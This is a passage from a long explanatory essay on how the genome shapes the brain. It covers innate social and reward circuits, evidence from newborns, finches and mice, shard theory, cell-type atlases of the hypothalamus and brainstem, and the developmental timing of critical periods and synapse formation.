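Suppose "friend" is +1, "enemy" is −1 and importance is 1. A friend who seems pleased (+1) produces a reward of +1, which is a simple form of compassion. An enemy who seems upset (−1) also produces +1, which is spite. If dealing with your boss is twice as important to you as dealing with your neighbour, your boss's pleasure counts twice as much.

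Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. It responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts talking to you, and the other person is usually thinking about you then. You therefore get the reward mainly when people feel good while thinking about you, and you learn to seek out those situations without the genome having to represent status.

If this is right, it solves Sutskever's puzzle. But Byrnes is much less confident about the social circuits than about spiders, and calls his specific examples speculative and "oversimplified at best". In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he wants to show what kind of algorithm to look for, not to describe the real ones completely and accurately.

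### Newborns, finches and lonely mice

The theory needs innate detectors for other people, and faces are the best-studied case. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that babies have a simple innate mechanism outside the cortex that directs their attention to faces, and a separate one that learns what particular faces look like. Their main evidence was that newborns turn their heads and eyes further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow one with scrambled features.

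According to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, infants also prefer face-like patterns of dots to the same patterns upside down from very early on. One study reported this preference in fetuses during the last three months of pregnancy, but other researchers have questioned its methods. Whether the preference is innate is still debated. The macaques that Arcaro and colleagues raised without faces didn't look preferentially at faces when they finally saw some, which is evidence against an innate preference. An innate detector might fade without use, but then the absence of a preference would no longer count against the theory, and the theory would be harder to test.

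Attention to hands seems to increase with experience. In a study described in the same paper, children aged 3 to 30 months watched videos of other children playing. They spent more time looking at hands when the hands were doing something complicated, and this effect was stronger in older children. We would expect this if children learn about hands with help from a simpler cue, but we would also expect it under many other theories.

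Songbirds provide better evidence that an animal can get a reward for something its genome doesn't describe. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, then practises alone until his song resembles it. *Correctness is its own reward* explains that such learning typically happens without external rewards, so the bird must somehow construct its own standard of success.

In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing sounds that distorted some of the syllables the birds heard themselves sing. Neurons that send axons to Area X, the part of the striatum involved in song learning, fired less when a syllable sounded distorted and more when it didn't, according to the summary in *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms*. This resembles the reward prediction error in monkeys, except that the "reward" is a correct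 note instead of juice. Dopamine also seems necessary for the learning, because young finches copy the adult's song poorly if researchers deplete the dopamine in Area X, according to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*.

The error signal is highly specific. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15 percent of the dopamine neurons in this part of the brain connect to the song system, and that these are the ones that carry the error signal. Bursts of noise can lead a finch to change the pitch of a syllable, as if it were avoiding them, yet the birds preferred places where they heard such noise. The same sound can therefore discourage a way of singing while attracting the bird to a place, which is hard to explain with a single reward shared by the whole brain. Marblestone's theory of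 many training signals would predict this result.

In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone suggests that the finch first builds something like a Thought Assessor, which judges how well a note matches the memorised song, and then uses it to train the singing. The recordings are compatible with that, but they don't show where or how the brain compares the two. They do show that a genome can specify a reward for matching a memory without specifying the memory.

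Mice that have been alone seek company and interact more than usual when they get it, much as hungry animals eat more. In 2025, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported two connected groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that help control this innate social drive. One is active during isolation and promotes the search for company, and the other becomes active at reunion and reduces the need for it. The mice relied on touch to tell whether others were present.

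A genome that can't identify the neurons for "companion" can still connect touch sensors to a circuit in the hypothalamus, much as it connects taste sensors to circuits for hunger. The experiment is therefore evidence for a specific social reward with a crude trigger, touch. It provides little evidence about Thought Assessors, because an animal that responds to touch can satisfy the drive without a learned concept of company.

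### How much of the anatomy is confirmed?

Byrnes places most Thought Assessors in the striatum and neighbouring areas, including parts of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions. Each would send its prediction to a particular circuit in the steering subsystem and get a correction back, usually through dopamine neurons. He expects dozens to hundreds of assessors for bodily reactions such as goosebumps, freezing or the release of stress hormones. The idea has a biological precedent in the fruit fly's mushroom body, whose compartments have a similar layout.

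The evidence in mammals is suggestive at best. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* cites a 2023 study of two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins, which respond in different situations and connect to different targets. Byrnes also points to dopamine neurons that fire in bursts during unpleasant events. He expects Thought Assessors for bodily reactions in four of the five regions these neurons reach, but concedes that he has no decisive proof. Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", even though Marblestone is one of its main supporters.

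A direct test would be to find a small group of neurons that predicts one innate reaction in every animal, and show that each animal has learned its own set of triggers for it. Researchers would also have to show that the corrections come from the circuit that produces the reaction. Nobody has yet traced a complete loop of this kind for a social reaction in a mammal.

The steering subsystem may also be less capable than Byrnes claims. A commenter on *The "short-term predictor"* pointed to newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after only 11 to 13 days of gestation. This behavior seemed too complicated for a few fixed reflexes, and the newborns had hardly any time to learn it. Byrnes replied that infant rats suckle normally even after surgeons remove their cortex, and that following a smell and turning at obstacles might be enough to find a teat. The rats show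 that suckling doesn't require the cortex, but they still had the rest of what he calls the learning subsystem.

The commenter suggested that predictors might start with some useful weights and improve from there. Byrnes doubts this, at least in humans, but says it would change little in his theory because nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning. Leaving the weights to learning greatly reduces what the genome has to specify. If there were 1,000 predictors and 1,000 innate reactions, ten bits per predictor would be enough to assign the reactions, or about 1.3 kilobytes in total. Specifying the detectors and the reactions themselves would take more information, but the genome would not need a list of learned concepts for either.

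### Could a few crude rewards be enough?

The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain human values with less innate machinery. Like Byrnes, they assume that the cortex learns more or less from scratch and that the genome can't refer directly to learned concepts. But they think a few crude rewards, such as one for sugar on the tongue, could explain much of what people value.

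Suppose a baby drinks some juice and gets a reward. Learning makes the thoughts and actions that led to the juice more likely in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting set of tendencies a shard. At first, the shard may only make the baby reach for juice it can see, but as the child's understanding grows, the shard can influence plans to get juice from another room. A baby that gets food, warmth and comfort from its parents could learn to value their company in the same way, and later their approval.

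Shard theory is simpler than Byrnes's theory, but the genome has room for many detailed rewards, so it doesn't especially need the simplicity. The finches and mice also suggest that evolution has built more specialised signals than shard theory requires. A finch singing alone, for example, gets no food for an accurate note. Pope and Turner could add touch, faces and voices to their list of innate rewards without giving up the main idea, but the longer the list, the less their theory differs from Byrnes's.

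The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory conflicts with behaviour genetics. Twin studies find that genetic differences between people account for some of the variation in many values, including political and religious ones. Miller argued that if people learn their values from a few basic rewards that everyone shares, genes should not influence those values so much.

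One reply is that genes can affect the strength of a reward without specifying what people will learn to value. Suppose one pair of identical twins finds being with other people 50 percent more rewarding than another pair does. Both twins in the first pair may grow up to love parties, team sports and crowded churches, even if they live apart. A taste for parties would then be partly heritable, although no gene contains information about parties. Genetic differences in learning speed, sensitivity to pain or physical appearance could have similar effects.

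Heritability is also a poor guide to how much the genome specifies. Genes direct the growth of two legs, but differences in the number of legs people have are mostly due to accidents and disease, so the heritability is close to zero. Similarly, an innate drive equally strong in everyone would not show up in twin studies. Miller's evidence rules out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with identical rewards and learning abilities and only experience differs, but it can't show how many rewards the genome specifies.

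Miller also objects to using the genome's small size as an argument for learning. Evolution can leave information out of the genome if the environment reliably supplies it. Lungs need air to develop properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the atmosphere. Human development can likewise depend on babies growing up among people who feed them, look at them and pick things up. The mover detector would be useless to a child who never saw a hand move an object, but there were hardly any such children during human evolution.

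## Where in the brain are the distinct cell types, and what does that show?

If the genome specifies many separate drives and reflexes, each one needs its own circuit. The neurons in those circuits would probably need to use different genes, because growing axons need some way to recognise the right partners. Biologists have measured gene activity in millions of individual brain cells and found the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. Some researchers think this shows that most of the genome's detailed instructions for the brain are for the hypothalamus and brainstem.

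### How to make an atlas

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes it is using. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used RNA to map the whole adult mouse brain. They sliced the brains of 317 mice, cut out known regions and loosened the cells with an enzyme. A machine tagged each cell's RNA, so the researchers could read all the RNA together and still tell which cell it came from. They profiled about 7 million cells and kept 4 million after removing damaged cells and debris.

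A program then represented each cell as a list of numbers, one per gene, and grouped cells with similar lists. For example, if three cells had readings of (9, 0, 1), (8, 1, 0) and (0, 7, 1) for three genes, the first two would be grouped together. Repeated rounds of grouping produced 5,322 clusters, which the researchers treat as cell types. They also combined similar clusters into 338 broader subclasses.

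Loosening the cells destroys most of the information about where they were. To recover it, Yao and colleagues took thin slices of another mouse brain and used fluorescent probes to detect RNA from 500 genes without moving the cells. They then matched each of about 4.3 million cells in the slices to the cluster it most resembled.

### Many types in small regions

Nearly all the clusters, 5,205 of them, consist of neurons. Yao and colleagues divide most of these into six groups by location and by the chemicals the neurons release:

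| Neurons | Clusters | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, in the cortex and hippocampus | 517 | 38 |
| Inhibitory, in the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 | 52 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 | 73 |
| Excitatory, in the thalamus and a small neighbouring area | 148 | 10 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin, in the brainstem | 1,431 | 84 |
| Inhibitory, in the brainstem and cerebellum | 1,040 | 75 |

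The second and third groups overlap, so the columns add up to more than the true totals. The last two groups contain nearly half of all neuronal clusters, and only a few of those are in the cerebellum. The researchers profiled far more cells from the cortex and related areas than from the hypothalamus or brainstem but found fewer clusters there, so the number of cells sampled doesn't explain the pattern.

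A second mouse atlas gave much the same result. For *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) read RNA from about 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters. They estimated they had found about 90 percent of the types their method could detect. The midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, had the greatest diversity of cell types, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

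The main atlas of the adult human brain is less detailed. According to Scientific American, Kimberly Siletti's team read RNA from more than 3 million cells at 106 locations. Most of the tissue came from three male donors. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus again had many more types of neurons than the cortex. Siletti said this slightly surprised the team and suggested that it reflects the complexity of the brainstem's circuits.

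Some human neurons hardly form clear groups. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes "splatter neurons", which vary more in their gene activity than any other neurons from the same tissue. They are relatively common in the brainstem and thalamus and rarest in the part of the brain that includes the cortex and striatum.

Yao and colleagues found more cell-type clusters in a single cortical area than in many individual structures of the hypothalamus or brainstem. But neighbouring cortical areas share many of their types, while structures deep in the brain tend to have their own. In the atlas of Langlieb and colleagues, 60 percent of the clusters that could be mapped were confined to three or fewer small structures.

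The distribution of cell types is relevant to the dispute between Zador and Byrnes over inherited wiring. If each cortical area inherited detailed connections for its own job, we might expect each to have many cell types of its own. Some areas do have a few, but the types are similar overall across areas, which counts against such area-specific wiring, though not against a standard circuit repeated across the cortex.

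### The scaling argument

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko adopt Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. They propose that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, expands by making more copies of a few standard circuits, while the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, expands by adding new circuits with their own types of neurons.

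They compare the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the code that applies a country's tax rules, where each exception needs its own instructions. But a learning algorithm needs little extra code to handle more data.

Chen and Macosko express the difference as a power law:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)^exponent

If the exponent is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and if it is above 1, they increase faster. Chen and Macosko put the learning subsystem below 1 and the steering subsystem above 1, but don't give values for the exponents. Suppose they were 0.2 and 1.2, and that both subsystems started with 100 types among a million neurons:

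| Neurons | Types, exponent 0.2 | Types, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 10 million | 158 | 1,585 |
| 100 million | 251 | 25,119 |

With the low exponent, the average number of neurons per type rises from 10,000 to about 400,000. With the high exponent, it falls to about 4,000, because the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons.

The argument does not need an exponent above 1. If a brainstem were made of separate structures, each with 1,000 neurons and five cell types found nowhere else, a region with ten structures would have 10,000 neurons and 50 types, and one with 100 structures would have 100,000 neurons and 500 types. The number of types would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so the exponent would be exactly 1, but the genome would still need new instructions for every structure.

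The review's evidence for the pattern comes from comparing regions of the mouse brain, so it doesn't show what happens when a brain gets larger during evolution. If the same pattern held across species, and a human brainstem had ten times as many neurons as a mouse brainstem, an exponent of 1.2 would predict about 16 times as many types. The human atlas is a poor test of this prediction, because it includes only about one in 50,000 of the brain's neurons. It has fewer subclusters in the entire brain than the mouse atlases have clusters, but it could easily have missed rare types.

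Measured diversity also depends on how the brain is divided into regions. Chen and Macosko include the thalamus among the most diverse areas, but they group it with the hypothalamus in a larger region. Yao and colleagues found relatively few types in the thalamus itself. The contrast in diversity is clearest between the cortex or cerebellum and the hypothalamus or brainstem, and less clear for the regions in between.

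The review isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory either. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the concept of the two subsystems. They were also the senior researchers on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, so they are offering an explanation for a pattern that their own data helped reveal. The pattern is better supported, because Yao and colleagues found it with separate data and different methods.

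### Why innate wiring needs different cells

When Marblestone described this theory to Patel in 2025, Patel repeatedly asked why each reward would need a different type of cell. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault took up the question in a 2026 essay, part of which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*. Mineault used to think of cell types as an "implementation detail", but now sees them as a useful way to understand innate behaviour.

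Rewards are connected to cell types through the way neurons find their partners. A growing axon reaches its destination by responding to nearby molecules, including those on the surfaces of other cells. A rule such as "connect A to B" can work if A cells make a receptor that fits a molecule on B cells. The surrounding cells must lack that combination, or the axons will connect to the wrong cells. Which molecules a cell makes depends on which genes it uses, so A and B have to differ from their neighbours in gene activity.

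Suppose two groups of neurons are mixed in the hypothalamus. One responds to dehydration and should make the animal drink, while the other responds to cold and should make it shiver. If both groups express exactly the same genes, a rule based on molecules can't direct their axons to different targets. Learning might separate them later, but then the wiring wouldn't be innate. A third drive with its own target would need a third group with its own molecular markers.

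Learned concepts don't have this problem, because Byrnes's predictors learn which cortical neurons are relevant from those neurons' activity. His theory therefore needs special cell types for the innate flinch but not for the learned concept of a spider.

Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that cell types differ in the molecules involved in wiring. A program that used only 857 genes for adhesion molecules, which help cells attach to and recognise one another, assigned neurons and other cells to the correct subclass with 88 percent accuracy. Many other genes also differ between types, but adhesion genes are somewhat more informative than average, as we would expect from the wiring argument. With 534 adhesion genes the accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 75 percent for 534 genes chosen at random from those that distinguish clusters.

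Adult cells also provide only indirect evidence about wiring, because a gene that guides an axon in an embryo may be inactive later. Atlases of the developing brain can help. For example, the 2025 atlas of the fetal human cortex shows that some neurons there already differ before birth. To link such differences to innate wiring, researchers would still need to change the genes involved and see whether the axons grow to different places.

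Cells of the same type can also follow different wiring rules. A gradient can give them different amounts of the same surface molecule, so their axons connect in an orderly map. Cells that form earlier may connect to partners that are no longer available to later ones. The number of types is therefore only a rough guide to how many connections the genome can specify separately.

### Are the counts reliable?

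The number of types depends on how much difference researchers require between them. Langlieb and colleagues kept dividing their clusters until they could no longer find at least three distinct marker genes to separate them. A stricter threshold would have given fewer types. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 clusters, 262 of them neuronal.

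*A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* (Agmon and Barth, 2024) reviews the classification of somatostatin interneurons, a group of inhibitory neurons found mainly in the cortex and hippocampus. In less than ten years, the proposed number of types rose from three to six, then to about 20, 45 and 73. Part of this increase came from sampling more of the brain. But Agmon and Barth argue that many of the finest divisions may simply split up a continuous range of gene activity, or may reflect a cell's depth in the cortex or how active it was just before the measurement.

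Agmon and Barth recommend dividing this group into about ten broader types in the cortex. These correspond fairly well to 13 types found by recording neurons' electrical activity, tracing their shapes and reading their RNA. This agreement suggests that the broader divisions matter for what the neurons do. Nobody has reported differences in function that match many of the finer divisions.

The contrast between regions doesn't depend on the finest divisions between cells, so it could survive even if researchers have divided cells too finely everywhere and the totals are wrong. The mouse atlas groups its 5,205 neuronal clusters into 315 subclasses. The two groups from the brainstem and cerebellum make up 47 percent of the clusters and 50 percent of the subclasses. Excitatory neurons in the cortex and hippocampus make up 10 percent of the clusters and 12 percent of the subclasses.

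The brainstem may be even more diverse than it appears. Yao and colleagues warn that their atlas may not fully represent it, because large neurons are easily damaged when researchers separate the cells. They added a small set of measurements from cell nuclei to recover some of the missing types.

Continuous variation is a more serious problem for the scaling argument. If cortical neurons change gradually from front to back, a count of separate types leaves out the information that produces the gradient. Some of that information could be important for wiring, as the experiments with the growth factor FGF8 showed. The cortex may therefore have more inherited structure than its number of types suggests, although a smooth gradient can take very little information to specify.

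### How much information is in a type?

We can't convert the number of types directly into bits of genetic information, because a new type may need little more than a new combination of existing genes. Langlieb and colleagues looked for the smallest set of genes that would distinguish each type from all the others. They succeeded for 93 percent of the types, usually with about three genes. These sets included an unusually large number of transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off.

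Yao and colleagues found that combinations of transcription factors identify cell subclasses almost as well as the full set of genes that distinguish them. The same factors also serve different purposes. One set that marks inhibitory neurons in the brainstem is best known for controlling the development of blood cells. Because existing genes can be reused in this way, a new cell type can evolve without an entirely new set of genetic instructions.

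The types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are also more similar to one another than those in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum are. A hundred closely related types might therefore take less information to specify than ten very different ones. But each of the hundred may have its own targets, which also take information to specify.

By a rough calculation, the genome could specify a very large number of innate connections between cell types without listing individual synapses. Choosing one type out of 5,322 takes log₂(5,322), or about 12.4 bits, so a rule that specifies a sending type and a receiving type takes about 25 bits. A list of 100,000 such rules would need roughly 310 kilobytes, about 5 percent of a 6-megabyte budget for the brain. This estimate doesn't include the regulatory DNA that makes the types different.

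### Rewards, reflexes and learning rules

Some cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are clearly involved in drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe. Stimulating nearby parts of the human brain has caused despair and shame. These results are more direct evidence than a count of clusters because they connect the cells' activity to what the animal or person feels or does.

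In the mouse atlas, Yao and colleagues found 26 cell clusters that came mostly or entirely from one sex. Most were in the hypothalamus, hindbrain and neighbouring areas linked to the amygdala. We would expect this pattern if these regions contain circuits for innate behaviours that differ between the sexes, such as mating, but the atlas doesn't show what the clusters do.

Researchers know the function of only a small share of the other types. Langlieb and colleagues note that researchers have hardly used modern methods to study a substantial fraction of them. Many probably help control breathing, blood pressure, eye movements or swallowing. These functions may need elaborate inherited circuits that supply no reward to the cortex. Yao and colleagues similarly suggest that the variety of types deep in the brain is due to functions needed for survival, such as feeding, reproduction and keeping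 the body's internal state stable.

The retina shows that a region can have many cell types without being mainly a reward system. It contains dozens of types of neurons in precise circuits, many of which detect particular features of an image, and this diversity is good evidence of specialised wiring. In the brainstem too, a new cell type could be part of a reward circuit, a sensory detector or a reflex.

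We can infer even less about learning rules from the number of types. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, interpret small differences between cortical areas as settings of a shared learning algorithm, which fits the data. But a complicated algorithm doesn't need many kinds of cells. Neurons in the mouse motor cortex, for example, use two rules at once. Those rules depend on molecules inside the cell and at its synapses, which every neuron of that type can make from the same genes, so the genome could use a megabyte to specify how pyramidal cells learn without adding any types to the atlas.

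## What timetable does development impose on learning?

The same circuit can learn different things at different ages, so cell types, wiring and learning rules don't fully determine what a brain learns. Genes can also influence when a circuit changes easily, when different kinds of information reach it, and when the body gains new abilities. A newborn's visual cortex, for example, is still maturing and receives blurred images with little colour. It gets few close views of toys across the room until the baby can crawl.

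### When the visual cortex can change

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to study what happens when a young animal can use only one eye. Signals from the two eyes stay mostly separate until they reach the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to both eyes. In kittens that had one eye closed, neurons there largely stopped responding to that eye and responded more to the open one. A Hebbian rule could explain this simply, because the neurons fire mainly when input from the open eye is active, which strengthens those connections at the expense of the others.

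Researchers measure the balance with an ocular dominance index:

index = (response to opposite eye − response to same-side eye) / (sum of the two responses)

Each half of a mouse's visual cortex normally responds about twice as strongly to the eye on the opposite side of the head, so the index comparing the two eyes' responses is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or 0.33. If closing that eye halved its response and raised the other to 1.5, the index would fall to (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 1.5), or −0.2. According to *Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity*, mice are most sensitive to having one eye closed during a critical period of about ten days, starting around day 20 after birth. People also have a critical period. *Autism*, a review of critical-period research, reports that abnormal input to one eye in infancy can permanently blur that eye's vision unless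 doctors correct the problem during childhood. The same disturbance does much less harm in an adult.

Takao Hensch and colleagues traced the start of this period to inhibitory neurons, which release the chemical GABA. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying Activity-Dependent GABAergic Synapse Development and Plasticity* reviews their experiments. Mice without GAD65, an enzyme that makes GABA at synapses, showed no shift after losing the use of an eye. The shift returned when the researchers infused the cortex with diazepam, a sedative that strengthens GABA's effect. In normal young mice, diazepam made the critical period start early. Inhibition therefore helps cause the change in plasticity.

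Heimel, van Versendaal and Levelt (2011), in *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*, discuss two possible reasons why more inhibition makes a circuit easier to change. The inhibitory synapses may themselves change, or inhibition may create the conditions in which excitatory synapses can. Heimel and colleagues are less sure that inhibition also ends the critical period. Some of the evidence that it does comes from mice that produce extra BDNF, a growth factor. Their inhibitory circuits mature early and their critical period also ends early, which *Visual Cortex Plasticity* interprets as inhibition reaching a second threshold.

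Genes and experience together set when the critical period starts. As *GABA through the Ages* describes, inhibition in the visual cortex triples before and during the critical period, but raising an animal in the dark prevents the increase and delays the period. Light makes a protein called Otx2 move from the retina to the cortex, where it helps certain inhibitory neurons mature. So an inherited rule can be short, something like "start when light has arrived and inhibition is strong enough", and still suit an animal whose eyes begin working late.

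Other areas mature later. *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy*, a brain-imaging study, found that in both humans and macaques, areas for sensation and movement mature before association areas, which combine information from many sources. The process took much longer in humans. Inhibitory neurons may contribute to this order. Sicher, Beloate and colleagues (2026) report in *Prolonged developmental programming of somatostatin neurons defines adolescent remodeling* that one type, somatostatin neurons, keeps changing in a frontal area of the cortex after its counterparts in a touch area have largely settled. A staggered order could make learning easier by giving later areas steadier input from the areas that matured first. But the order alone doesn't show that animals benefit from it.

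### Learning a first language late

Language seems to have a sensitive period too, although researchers can't deprive children of language to test it. Second languages are poor evidence, because someone who starts French at 20 has already learned one language and may confuse the two. Deaf people provide a better comparison, because many grow up with hearing parents who don't sign and have little access to any language until they meet signers at school.

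In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at similar ages. One group had learned a spoken language before becoming deaf. The other had been born deaf and had little early exposure to language. The first group became much better signers. Early sign language helped with English in the same way, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether the first language is spoken or signed.

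Age alone can't explain this, because both groups started signing at about the same age. Early exposure to a language, or something that comes with it, such as years of conversation with parents, must matter. It is less clear whether a critical period ended, as happens in the visual cortex. Learning a first language may instead build knowledge that makes every later language easier to learn, so a child who missed it would fall behind even if their synapses were as changeable as ever.

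### A blurred and nearly colourless start

A timetable can also affect learning by changing the input. Newborns see little detail, and their colour-detecting cone cells don't mature until they are about four months old, according to The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024). This may simply be a limitation of an unfinished eye, but it may also be useful. The National Eye Institute's *Study explains why brain can robustly recognize images even without color* argues that a baby who gets little information about colour has to tell objects apart by their brightness, and keeps that ability after colour vision improves.

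Project Prakash, which Pawan Sinha of MIT started in 2005, let researchers look for such an effect in people. It finds children in India who were born blind from treatable conditions such as cataracts, and provides surgery. After surgery, their brains receive colourful images straight away, without the usual months of poor colour vision. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten of these children months or years after surgery. The children recognised markedly fewer objects when the pictures had no colour, whereas removing the colour made no difference for children of the same age with normal sight.

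This is weak evidence that poor early colour vision helps. With only ten treated children, the result depends on the choice of statistical model, and a reanalysis with a different model found no evidence that they relied more on colour than the others did. The children had also missed years of all vision, not just colour. Many still can't see fine detail after surgery (*Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery*), and colour is especially useful when outlines are blurred. A fair test would compare two learners that differ only in the order of their images, which is possible with artificial networks but not with children.

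### From faces to hands

A baby's body has a large influence on what the baby sees. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) analysed more than 72,000 images from small head cameras that 22 infants wore at home, to find out how the view changes with age. The youngest infants had faces in view for about 15 minutes of every waking hour, but the oldest, at 11 months, for only 5 minutes. The youngest saw the faces of just a few people, mostly close up and with both eyes visible.

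In *From faces to hands*, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) extended this to age two with 143 hours of video from 34 children. Hands became more common with age as faces became rarer. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* adds that people are in view equally often at both ends of this age range, so the change isn't due to older children being left alone more. When hands appear in the pictures from one- and two-year-olds, they are touching an object more than 85 percent of the time. Such pictures are a good source of examples for the "mover" rule of Ullman and colleagues, which picks out hands by how they set things in motion.

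Infants see a lot of faces before they see a lot of hands, and no gene needs to specify that order. Newborns can't sit up, so they spend a lot of time in someone's arms, near that person's face. *What have we learned about infant visual attention* links the later shift towards hands to better control of posture and to crawling and walking, which give children more choice in what they look at. A genetic programme for muscles and balance can therefore change what the visual cortex learns from.

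The decline in faces is less clear in some settings. In one laboratory study of children playing with their parents, 12-month-olds saw slightly fewer faces than either 8- or 16-month-olds. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months playing at home. Their camera covered about three times as much of the vertical view as those used in earlier studies. In the middle of the picture, faces became much rarer early on, then slightly more common after the first year. In the top third, they became more common during the second year before declining again.

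A camera with a narrower view would have missed many of those faces, so earlier studies may have overstated how completely faces disappear. The timing roughly matched the ages at which children learned to sit, stand and walk. But each child was recorded at only one age, and a match in timing isn't enough to separate the effects of a new skill from those of everything else that changes as children grow.

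### Three decades of pruning

Synaptic pruning in the human prefrontal cortex continues well past puberty. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted the spines on pyramidal neurons from people who had died at ages from a few days to 91 years. Density in one group of neurons was highest between ages 2.5 and 7, at two to three times the adult level, then fell gradually and reached the adult level only at about 30. Researchers had assumed that pruning was over by the end of puberty, but the study behind this assumption included only one brain from someone between 15 and 32.

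Losing synapses can be a way of learning if activity determines which ones survive. Suppose a neuron starts with 20,000 synapses and keeps half of them. There are nearly 2^20,000 possible selections, so the selection can store up to about 20,000 bits. At that rate, pruning only 2,400 neurons could store 6 megabytes, the whole illustrative budget for the brain. The genome can set the number of surplus synapses and how long they last, but experience or chance must decide most of the selection. Petanjek and colleagues recorded the density of spines and not which ones disappeared, so their counts don't show whether experience or chance decides.

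### Clocks inside the cell

How fast a neuron matures depends partly on the neuron itself, not only on the brain around it. Human cortical neurons transplanted into mouse brains need about nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while mouse neurons grown from stem cells need four weeks. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, looked for the cause in epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect how easily a cell can use its genes but don't change the DNA sequence.

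Ciceri and colleagues grew human neurons from stem cells in a dish, timing the process so that nearly all of them formed within a few days of each other. The precursor cells already had marks on many of the genes that mature neurons need. Some marks promote a gene's activity and others block it, and together they leave the gene ready for use but mostly switched off. An enzyme called EZH2 adds one of the blocking marks. The researchers inhibited it for eight days in the precursors, then washed the drug away before the neurons formed. The neurons that came from these precursors matured faster. By day 35 of the experiment, their genes linked to maturity were about as active as those in untreated neurons at day 50. They also fired more readily and had more synapses.

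Energy production also affects how fast neurons mature. *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (Iwata, Casimir and colleagues, 2023) compared mitochondria, the structures that use oxygen to release energy from food, in human and mouse neurons. After two weeks, stimulated mouse neurons used more than ten times as much oxygen as human ones. The researchers then gave human neurons fatty acids and a drug that steers more fuel into the mitochondria. At 24 days, the treated neurons were as mature in shape as untreated ones at 58 days. Reducing mitochondrial activity in mouse neurons slowed their dendrite growth.

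Neither treatment made human neurons mature as fast as mouse neurons. Even after the metabolic treatment, human cells at 24 days had fewer synapses than mouse cells at 13 days, so other factors must contribute, including SRGAP2C, a gene found only in humans that slows synapse maturation. Still, the experiments show that a few adjustments can change the pace considerably, and slowing development takes far less genetic information than specifying a new set of connections.

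### Is slower development better for learning?

Direct counts of synapses don't fit the progression given in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, in which synapse formation typically takes weeks in mice, months in macaques and 5 to 10 years in humans. Humans learn more than other animals and develop more slowly, and the paper describes the common view that slow synapse formation underlies our learning abilities. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, used electron microscopes to count synapses at several ages. Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*, examined chimpanzees. The table combines their results with the human data from Petanjek and colleagues.

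| Species | Age at highest measured density | Part of cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 105 days | Visual |
| Macaque | 75 days | Visual |
| Chimpanzee | 3 to 5 years | Four areas, including prefrontal |
| Human | 2.5 to 7 years | Prefrontal |

Macaques live much longer than mice and can learn more complicated things, yet their synapses form on roughly the same schedule. Chimpanzees have a long period of synapse growth, much like ours, but don't develop language. If these figures are right, macaques don't need slow synapse formation for their abilities, and it isn't enough to produce human abilities such as language. The macaque evidence is limited, since Wildenberg and colleagues studied only three animals, each at a different age, and none between 75 days and about eight years old. However, older studies also found that macaque synapses peak at around three months.

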